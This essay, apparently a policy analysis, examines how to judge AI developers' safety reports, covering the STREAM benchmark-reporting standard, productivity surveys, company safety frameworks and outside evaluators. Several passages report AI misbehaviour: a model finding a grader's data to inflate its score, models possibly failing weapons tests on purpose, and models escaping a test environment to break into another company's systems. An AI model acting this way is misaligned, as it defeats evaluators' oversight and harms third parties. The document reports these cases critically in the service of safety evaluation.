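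*A New Stanford Index to Assess the Transparency of Leading AI Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticized the scoring of the 2023 edition. That edition gave no partial credit, and a company lost only one point for withholding something as important as access to its training data. The article said companies might game the scores instead of closing their most serious gaps. Equal weights remain a problem in the 2025 edition. All 13 companies earned one point for publishing their terms of use and another for a change log. Together, these count for twice as much as testing a model's risks before release.

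Any other set of weights would also reflect somebody's judgement, and hidden or complicated weights would be harder to challenge. The researchers publish the score for every indicator, so readers can apply their own weights. Counting only the ten indicators on risks and safeguards moves OpenAI from seventh place to a tie for second with Anthropic, and Writer from second to sixth. The total is therefore a poor guide for readers with a specific concern, who would do better to look up the relevant indicators.

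For readers concerned about catastrophic risk, the choice of indicators is a bigger problem than their weights. Twenty of the 100 indicators in 2025 were about training data, including how companies treat the workers who produce it. Even on a generous count that includes incident reporting, whistleblower protection and user feedback channels, only about 26 cover risk, safeguards and oversight, so roughly three-quarters of the score comes from other subjects. The risk indicators treat bias and unreliability in the same way as help with weapons, and no indicator covers elicitation. The top score, 95, went to IBM, whose model cost about $10 million to build by the company's own estimate, a tiny amount by frontier standards. IBM may deserve that score for openness, but its model was never among those most likely to cause a catastrophe.

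The researchers did not set out to measure catastrophic risk alone, and copyright holders, data workers and people who live near data centers have good reasons to want the other facts. Some upstream facts also matter for severe risks. For instance, California's law applies only above a certain amount of training computation, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers a company without knowing how much computation the company used. In 2025, only IBM and Writer disclosed that figure.

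## Judging a report by the evidence it shows

On a stricter view, a report of any length is good if a competent reader can check whether its evidence supports its conclusion. IBM's benchmark scores, which earned a point in the Stanford index, would do badly on this test.

The most detailed rules of this kind are in STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. An appendix offers preliminary advice on "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help, but the standard itself does not cover them.

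STREAM has 28 criteria. A developer gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for a fuller answer. Some criteria are alternatives (one set applies to human graders and another to automatic ones), so no single test has to meet all 28. McCaslin and colleagues consider every criterion that applies necessary for outside scrutiny. All the information must be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for facts that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. A developer may withhold hazardous details if an independent body that has seen them vouches for them in the report.

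### What each criterion catches

Three criteria link the test to a threat. First, the developer must name the type of attacker, the kind of weapon and the ability that would make a difference. One of the sample answers in STREAM describes novices with about $15,000 who lack laboratory skills and would therefore benefit from expert advice on technique. This criterion helps readers spot irrelevant tests, since a model can do well on a textbook quiz and still be unable to help with laboratory work. Second, the developer must state which scores would show that the ability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. Otherwise it could change the threshold after seeing the result. Third, it must print a sample question and answer, redacted if necessary, so that readers can see whether a test of "weapons knowledge" requires encyclopedia facts or a working protocol.

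The nine criteria on test construction cover faults in the test. Readers need to know how many questions it has, because a short test gives noisy results. If the developer used only part of a longer test, readers also need to know how it chose the questions. They need the answer format, because a model that guesses at random will get a quarter of four-option questions right. They also need to know who wrote the answer key and who checked it. If 10% of the key is wrong, a perfect model will score only about 90%, and its developer may think the model can still improve.

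For open-ended answers, the developer must describe the graders, the instructions they received and how often they agreed. If another model did the grading, the developer must name it and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. Automatic graders sometimes favor models from their own family. Changes in grading can also make scores harder to compare over time. OpenAI warned in its August update on GPT-5.6 that readers should not generally treat scores from older system cards as directly comparable, because graders, datasets and tests change.

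The next three criteria concern the model. The first is which version the developer tested, since an early snapshot may be weaker than the released product. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a company-by-company comparison, Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, though it did not test for chemical risk.

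Developers must also state which safeguards were active and how hard they tried to get around them, because refusals can lower a model's score on questions it could answer correctly. SecureBio, which designs biology tests for AI, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in some of its test sets. If a model refuses half the questions and gets 80% of the others right, its raw score is 40%, but an attacker with a working jailbreak would have a model that scores 80%.

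The remaining criterion in this group is elicitation, including the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing limits. In an invented example from the standard, a model averages 47% under normal conditions but reaches 64% with extra software support, a bigger budget and the best of five attempts. If the danger threshold were 60%, a developer that reported only the 47% would wrongly place the model below it.

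Three criteria on results guard against noise and selective reporting. The developer must give suitable summary figures (often the average and the maximum), a margin of error with the number of runs, and the results under other test conditions or a statement that it tried none. The margin of error is often large. If a model gets 60% right on a test of 33 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its score is roughly 43% to 77%, assuming the questions are a random sample of those that could test the skill. A rise from 55% to 60% on such a test could easily be due to chance.

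Five criteria cover the human baseline, meaning people's scores on the same test, which gives readers a sense of scale. The developer must state how many people took the test, how it recruited them, their qualifications, their scores, and the time, tools and incentives they had. Tired or badly paid experts will produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison, such as a threshold set by a panel of biosecurity experts. Earlier models alone are a poor comparison, because each new model may be only slightly better than the last even as the series reaches a dangerous level.

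The last five criteria cover how the developer gets from results to a decision. The developer must state its conclusion and how much each test contributed to it, what evidence would have changed it, and how it expects performance to improve in the coming months. It must also state how long its staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed. Readers can use this information to identify conclusions that no result could have changed, reviews rushed through in the final days before release, and disagreements that would otherwise have stayed private.

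### Rewriting a vague claim

A developer might write that its model "performs above human average on biology tasks." McCaslin and colleagues mention that developers use the phrase "above human average" without saying how expert the humans are. The humans could be random adults, undergraduates or professional virologists.

A first revision specifies the skill and who the model is compared with: "The model is better than virologists at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures." Readers can now disagree with the claim, but they still cannot test it.

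A second revision adds numbers: "The model answered 58% of 100 questions correctly, and 20 virologists averaged 50%." With 100 questions, the confidence interval for the model runs from about 48% to 68%, which includes the virologists' average. The evidence therefore doesn't support "better than", and readers couldn't have discovered this from the original sentence.

A third revision adds the test conditions and the consequence:

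> We tested the version of the model that we later released, with its safeguards switched off, on 100 questions about failed virology experiments. For each question it had to select every correct answer from a list. It could search the web, and we counted its first attempt. Over ten runs it averaged 58% (95% confidence interval 48–68%). Twenty virologists with doctorates took the same test, with web access and five minutes per question, and averaged 50% (43–57%). Before the test, we told a government institute that only a score below 40% would persuade us that the model lacked expert-level skill. It scored higher, so we added the safeguards our framework requires. Researchers can request the questions from the test's designers.

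The claim is now less impressive but much more useful, because readers can repeat the test, recruit different virologists, or object that five minutes was too short for the experts to do their best. They can also argue that 40% is the wrong threshold.

Safety reports still included loose comparisons with humans in 2026. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that, on automated AI research, the model "remains well below the capability level of our human engineers". That summary does not name the tasks or give the size of the gap. Anthropic was more candid in the same card about biological and chemical weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the threshold for help with novel weapons, but added that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

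### How published reports compare

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed at the time.

For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report partly met the criterion for some test, and for eight, at least one report fully met it. No report came close to 16 on its own. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying one another, and in some cases by copying a few facts from a benchmark's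 original paper.

No report met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, fully describing elicitation, and stating concretely which results would have changed the conclusion.

Three cases show how much a missing detail can matter. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its chart showed steady progress and no obvious cause for alarm. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. (On one of these tests the experts had faced a harder format.)

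OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, using a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later ran the version it recommends, in which a model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden this improvement, perhaps because both models had reached its ceiling. OpenAI disclosed the format, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

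Anthropic's Opus 4 report included a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" but printed none of the questions, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a sequence of steps.

These scores involve judgement, and all three researchers had helped write STREAM. They reduced the risk of bias by recording their reasons and sending them to the companies for comment. Their sample is too small and too old to rank developers now, and they had the impression that reports had become more detailed.

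### Formats for other risks

McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to cyberattacks and AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward. That seems right for capability tests, since reports on them need the same facts about questions, elicitation and baselines. It is less clear that STREAM would extend as easily to tests of a model's tendencies, such as whether it would deceive its developer, because these tests have no natural human score for comparison.

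*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short form for reporting evaluations in general. The form lists each test with its metric and prompting method, along with any outside risk assessment. The paper also calls for developers to publish a procedure for challenging the claims they make. A fixed form makes gaps easy to see. For example, the sample card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base lists 11 capability tests but has only "N.A" under safety evaluations.

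*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) automates this work with a system that combines public test results with information about each benchmark and model, then flags missing details. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 100,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

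The disagreement between organisations is the most informative of these figures because it suggests that unreported settings often change the score. The 96.5% figure should be treated with more caution because much of the data comes from a community repository, which may lack settings that developers published elsewhere. The figures also cover AI evaluation in general, and tests for weapons skills are only a small part of that.

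### A productivity figure without its survey

Developers base some safety conclusions on judgement rather than benchmarks. In April 2026 Anthropic assessed whether Claude Mythos Preview could double the pace of AI progress, a threshold in its safety framework. By then its automated tests were of little use, because recent models had scored above nearly all the levels meant to rule the danger out. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the model was below the threshold, mainly because it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. A senior official made this qualitative judgement, and the company acknowledged that "it is inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

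The supporting evidence included a survey in which technical employees estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos than without AI. The geometric mean of their answers (an average that limits the effect of a few very large ones) was "on the order of 4×". Anthropic argued that the overall pace of progress had still risen less than twofold, because research also needs computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

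The card did not include the survey question or the number of people who answered it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists four things that such a figure could measure:

- how much faster everyone would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, to make up for losing AI
- how many times larger the workforce would have to be to make up for losing it
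- how much longer last week's work would have taken without it
- what share of the work AI now does.

The first is worth far more to a company than the others. Last week's work might have taken four times as long without AI partly because employees used it for minor tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

The definition also determines how close the company was to its threshold. Redwood Research uses a rough formula for the first meaning:

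speed of AI research = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, a fourfold labour gain makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to such research and one-third to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. The pace of overall progress would double at a labour gain of about 5.3, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies a gain of about 40.

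Redwood's exponents are guesses too. If the exponent on labour were 0.3 or 0.7, which it finds somewhat plausible, a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3 or 2.1. Redwood does not believe that Anthropic had nearly reached the threshold, and its best guess for the true labour gain was about 1.55. Redwood objects that Anthropic published almost the only direct evidence about an unreleased model in a form that fits either a moderate or a radical speed-up.

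Question wording can greatly change such figures. In a survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI made their work about three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic had disclosed more about earlier surveys. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave the number of respondents (16), the range of their estimated gains (30% to 700%) and the median (100%). It also published the questions and answer options for its *Claude at Work Survey*. After Redwood's criticism, Anthropic added details of the Mythos survey to the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) dates that model's release to 16 April, nine days after the Mythos card. Adding the details so quickly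 suggests that neither secrecy nor cost had been much of an obstacle to publishing them.

### Cotra's case for more evidence first

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra extends this complaint to nearly everything companies publish about loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human oversight. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

Cotra argues that an auditor can verify only a claim that is precise enough to be wrong, and she thinks companies' claims about loss of control are "far too high-level and imprecise" for that. No company's claims cover all the important questions, either. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine its overseers, and good scores on existing tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. She believes the industry will eventually need shared,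 enforced safety standards. To write them, people first have to agree on how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well those measures work. She therefore thinks the greatest need is for companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. She calls this "evidence transparency."

In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that it now assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Readers learn which way the estimate moved and why, which is more than many companies offer. But it is hard to think of an observation that would prove "low" wrong. Auditors working under the White House accord may face many such claims.

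Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence:

- Companies could learn from one another. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so they read each other's system cards and risk reports, which seldom contain enough detail for them to copy a method and see whether it works.
- Scientists outside the industry could take part in writing standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but stand to gain much less than company employees from faster development, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
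- Readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether its investigation was thorough, and a company could hire a friendly one.

The third benefit makes the argument more credible, since it would expose her own employer to criticism. She also admits that full transparency is not achievable. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Readers still had to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could form their own view of the evidence.

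Her proposal and STREAM suit different stages of a science. STREAM works where researchers broadly agree on what to measure and need to report it properly. Researchers studying loss of control are still looking for good measurements, so a checklist drawn up now could make the wrong ones standard.

### Objections

Very few people can check this kind of evidence. A reader of a biology report may need to know virology, statistics and how to get the best out of a language model, and new reports arrive quickly. The Opus 4.7 card ran to 232 pages. Dhar and colleagues warn that heavy technical language shuts out non-experts, and Reuel and colleagues offer separate displays for researchers and policy readers. But judging reports by their evidence doesn't require every reader to be an expert. Three people found the gaps in the spring 2025 reports, and anyone can read their findings. This work is vulnerable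 because it depends on volunteers and small nonprofits, which choose what to examine. Redwood Research focused on one survey figure and the reasoning around it, and nobody has to check the rest of the card.

Detail can also obscure a report's main point. STREAM weights all its criteria equally, and for a test with human graders, three criteria cover the graders and only one covers the elicitation methods. A developer could therefore describe its graders perfectly, omit how it prompted the model, and still earn a respectable total. The criteria on interpretation partly remedy this, because they require the developer to rank its evidence and explain what decided its conclusion. A reader with little time could start with that part of the report and work backwards.

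A more basic difficulty is that a test can be fully reported and still be weak. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and they warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. A model that designs a working protocol has the skill, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have used poor prompts or given up too early. Safety conclusions usually depend on such failures. Developers can reduce this uncertainty with a very easy test, since a model that fails simple laboratory questions is unlikely to manage hard ones, but Anthropic's experience with Mythos shows that capable models soon pass such tests. Full reporting at least lets readers see how weak a test was, which they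 cannot tell from a score alone.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested, and full reporting helps less with that. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found the data the grader was using and trained a forecasting model on it. Anthropic caught this, threw out the affected scores and disclosed the episode. A more worrying possibility is that a model recognizes a weapons test and fails it on purpose. Its developer could then report a meaningless score and still meet all of STREAM's criteria, because none of them concerns signs that the model knew it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, warns that outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control unless they get deeper access to the models. Developers could publish how often a model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning, and whether its score changed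 when the test looked more like ordinary use. The first check would miss a model that kept its suspicions out of its written reasoning, but the second might still detect it.

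## Judging a report by what the company promised and did

A developer can report its tests perfectly and still release the model regardless of the results. Some researchers therefore judge safety documents as commitments. On this view, a useful document states what the company will do if a test goes badly, who will decide and what would stop a release. Outsiders then compare these promises with what the company does.

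Precise promises are easy to compare with what a company did. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) lists six signatories that still had not published one, including the French company Mistral.

Judging a report against a company's promise is harder when the company can rewrite the promise. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the next month, omitted the thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results.

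### Four scoring systems

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria for grading safety frameworks, when only four companies had published one. The criteria fall into three groups: whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can assess both. The rubric includes 21 indicators to make the criteria more concrete. To judge "robustness", for example, graders consider whether the company adds safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level, uses more than one method, stress-tests its plan and keeps it up to date. They grade the framework on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard").

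The rubric is now mainly of historical interest. Its designers suggested that researchers could apply it through surveys, expert workshops or audits, but did not grade any company themselves. They did not weight the criteria, though they acknowledged that some probably matter more than others. They also offered no sample commitments, so a company graded D would not learn what to write instead. Their distinction between a good plan and a plan the company will follow is still useful, because a framework can have either quality without the other.

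Stelling and colleagues, who did their study at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. They adapted these from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers the dangers a company looks for and how it expects them to cause harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements trigger action.
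- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, protection against loss of control, and monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it and what the public learns.

Each company scores between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and a commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". The researchers used their own judgement to set the weights within each dimension, and some are surprising. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for just over 3% of the total, while covering the known risks and justifying any omissions counts for 10%.

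Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score 51%, so most could improve a good deal by adopting one another's provisions. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

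Two of the scores should be read with some caution. Anthropic's is for a May 2025 version of its framework that it has since replaced. G42, a United Arab Emirates company, came third with 24%, but the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the company's framework.

The SaferAI study accepts companies' promises without checking whether they were kept. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept theirs. They divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the commitments. A company earned a point if the researchers found one of its own documents, available by the end of 2024, showing that it had done what it promised.

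The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. If the indicators count equally, as these figures suggest, the seven on public reporting together affect a company's score more than twice as much as the three on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Companies did worst on protecting weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero.

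The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest and most recent of these exercises. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, including answers from the five companies that completed a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

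| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

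The institute averages the domains equally, so the four indicators on safety frameworks have as much influence as the ten on information sharing. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that some gave a B and others a D. The grades for safety frameworks depend partly on SaferAI's categories and evidence, though the institute's reviewers did their own grading. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- in this domain without having published a framework, because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and signing general commitments.

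### What a release policy should contain

A reader who mainly wants to know what would stop a dangerous model needs only a small part of these scorecards. The release policy should specify six things:

- **Threat:** who could cause what harm with the model, and how much.
- **Threshold:** the level of ability at which the company will act.
- **Test:** how and when it will find out whether a model has reached that level.
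- **Safeguard:** what protection it will then require, and how well that protection must work.
- **Decision-maker:** the person or committee that approves or refuses a release.
- **Power to override:** who can release a model against safety advice, and who can stop a release that management wants.

With all six, an outsider could predict the company's decision from its test results. If one is missing, the company can often decide either way without breaking its promise.

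Suppose a developer worries that its model could help novices grow a dangerous virus. Before release, it could promise to run a laboratory trial with 200 novices, and to treat the model as dangerous if those using it succeed twice as often as those using a search engine. In that case, it would withhold the model until its safeguards blocked at least 99% of an outside tester's attempts to get dangerous help. The head of safety would decide whether to release the model. The chief executive could overrule a refusal only by publishing the reasons, and a board committee could stop a release that both had approved.

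The numbers in this policy might all be wrong, but critics could object to them before the company had a result to defend, and could later check whether the company had kept to them.

The policy should also cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI indicated to the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A rule that applied only at public release would have had no effect during that period.

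### Where company policies stop short

The Future of Life Institute describes the policies of five companies as of early June 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta had updated theirs in April, while OpenAI's and xAI's dated from 2025. The institute graded version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since reached version 3.4.

Most of the companies are fairly clear about the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For malicious use, xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Meta describes eight catastrophic outcomes but leaves out harms that people can already cause without general-purpose AI. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it in detail.

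Companies are much less clear about how likely such harm would have to be before they refused to proceed. None of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study combined the severity of a harm with an acceptable probability. A company willing to run a 1% risk of thousands of deaths could therefore publish the same definition as one that would accept only a 0.01% risk.

Thresholds are even vaguer. Most of the frameworks set them, but Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve at 10% or less on stating them in numbers. Companies often use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help counts as meaningful.

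OpenAI gives a figure for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it enables a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind once gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of its threshold for AI research. In version 3.0 it replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", which specifies neither the size of the increase nor the starting point. Meta uses benchmark scores to classify some cyber risks, but it discloses no thresholds or benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons.

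A threshold is of little use without a test to show whether a model has reached it. OpenAI runs automated evaluations and sometimes follows them with "deep dives", such as testing by outside experts. The institute found no clear mapping from OpenAI's thresholds to particular tests or scores, so readers cannot tell which result would place a model at "High".

xAI has almost the opposite problem. It sets numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, and tests for the former with questions it developed with SecureBio. But it does not connect the numbers to a particular threat scenario, or state which safeguards it will add if a model crosses them. xAI is unusually precise about its scores, yet a model could fail and readers still would not know what the company had to do next.

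Google DeepMind is clearest about safeguards against theft. It matches each critical capability level to a security level from the research organisation RAND, with the strictest for models that could automate AI research. However, Google only recommends these levels, and it adopts RAND's general goals, not the specific security measures.

Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its current protections for models that could help people make known types of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its commitments on sabotage by a model are weaker. It promises mainly to explore and share more about its systems' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring, which would not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI lists examples of safeguards but does not commit to using particular ones.

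None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored above 10% for setting measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A company that promises "robust" safeguards can wait until it sees the results to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

The companies differ most in how they describe the decision itself. This table follows the institute's account.

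| Company | Who decides | Who else could stop a release | Audit in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the chief executive has the final say | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if comparison with competitors plays a major role | Outside review of procedures, about once a year |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Outside security audits for "High" models |
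| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Nobody named | None described |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Board has oversight, but its power over releases is unspecified | None described |
| xAI | Not stated | Nobody named | None described |

The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Stelling and colleagues point out that these leaders can also act without the group's participation. These are serious weaknesses, since the group's advice matters most when a release is commercially attractive. But OpenAI is the only one of the five companies that gives a body outside management a general power to reverse management's decisions.

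Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. They normally do this after approving a risk report, and the institute could not establish whether either body can veto the decision. Google's wording is the least helpful of those that mention a decision-maker. An earlier version named three internal councils, so readers knew whom to hold responsible.

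It is also hard to predict a release from a company's policy alone, because some requirements depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without similar protection, but it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic may also justify a decision partly by comparing its risks with those of competitors. The institute's reviewers criticised such conditions, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports their view that four of these companies have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

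### Are these standards too strict?

Companies can fairly reply that nobody yet knows where to set many thresholds. A poorly chosen threshold may trigger expensive safeguards for a harmless model or reassure people about a dangerous one. Rigid rules can also distort the assessment, an argument Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, staff may be reluctant to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold if that means halting a major project.

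The SaferAI scores partly support this objection. A company that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would score only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds, but 75% for governance. This suggests that nobody has a good method for setting thresholds, but several companies have workable ways to organise decisions. Google, for example, could name the committee that approves its releases without any scientific advance.

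A company can publish a provisional number for a threshold and revise it openly. Anthropic provides marked-up copies of most changes to its policy, which went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One update revised a capability threshold. Readers can see what changed, but such frequent revisions may make them doubt that any particular threshold will still apply when a model reaches it.

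Critics may also question standards borrowed from aviation and nuclear power. Those industries developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and have long records of equipment failures. Frontier AI has no comparable record. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field and describe their criteria as an aspiration, so a score of 34% should not be read as a failing grade.

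The 51% ceiling is a fairer comparison because it comes entirely from promises that AI companies have already made. Even this may be too demanding, because the best provision for 24 of the 65 criteria came from outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are far from a danger threshold can easily promise to stop when they reach it. But other borrowed practices, such as internal audits and a dedicated risk officer, do not depend on how the technology works. Another reason to be stricter with AI than other industries were in their early years is that a company cannot safely wait to learn from its first accident if that accident could be catastrophic.

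Public evidence may also miss private compliance, which affects the White House scores most. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing anything about them. Companies have the best reason to stay silent about security, since a detailed account of how they guard model weights could help a thief. The eleven zeros show that outsiders lacked evidence of compliance, but some of those companies may have protected their weights well. Others largely do not develop models, so the commitment hardly suited them.

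Wang and colleagues reply that companies can probably disclose more without harming their security or business. They suggest that each signatory should publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what it did to fulfil each part. A company could confirm that it limits access to model weights without revealing how. Outside audits would be stronger evidence, depending on their scope. Anthropic's yearly review covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures worked.

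A company's private practice can also be worse than its public promises. The SaferAI study may overrate a company that writes detailed commitments and ignores them. The study also does not assess whether the promised measures would work, so it may overrate a company whose threshold is clear but too high to catch a dangerous model.

Strict grading could encourage weaker promises. If a company attracts more criticism for breaking a demanding commitment than for never making one, its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less. This concern arose in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally and explained why at length. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to have a commitment it will not follow. GovAI also worried that other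 developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Honesty makes a weak promise more informative, but it does not make the model safer. Graders can reduce the incentive to promise less by taking points off for vague wording, as SaferAI does. They could also score the strength of a company's promises separately from its record of keeping them. The White House study scores only whether companies kept their promises, and only for companies that signed, so a developer that promised nothing is left out of the results while one that signed and fell short gets a low score. Separate scores would show readers that the first developer broke no promises because it made none.

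## Judging a report through outsiders with private access

A scorecard based on public documents cannot show whether a company keeps its promises if the company publishes no evidence either way. Some people therefore think a company's report should be trusted only to the extent that a third-party evaluator has checked it against private evidence. Anthropic accepts much of this view in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their own evidence and conclusions.

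Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and the danger often depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Its example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. That behaviour arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, with staff working inside a developer, but the incident still supports it.

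### How METR reviews a report

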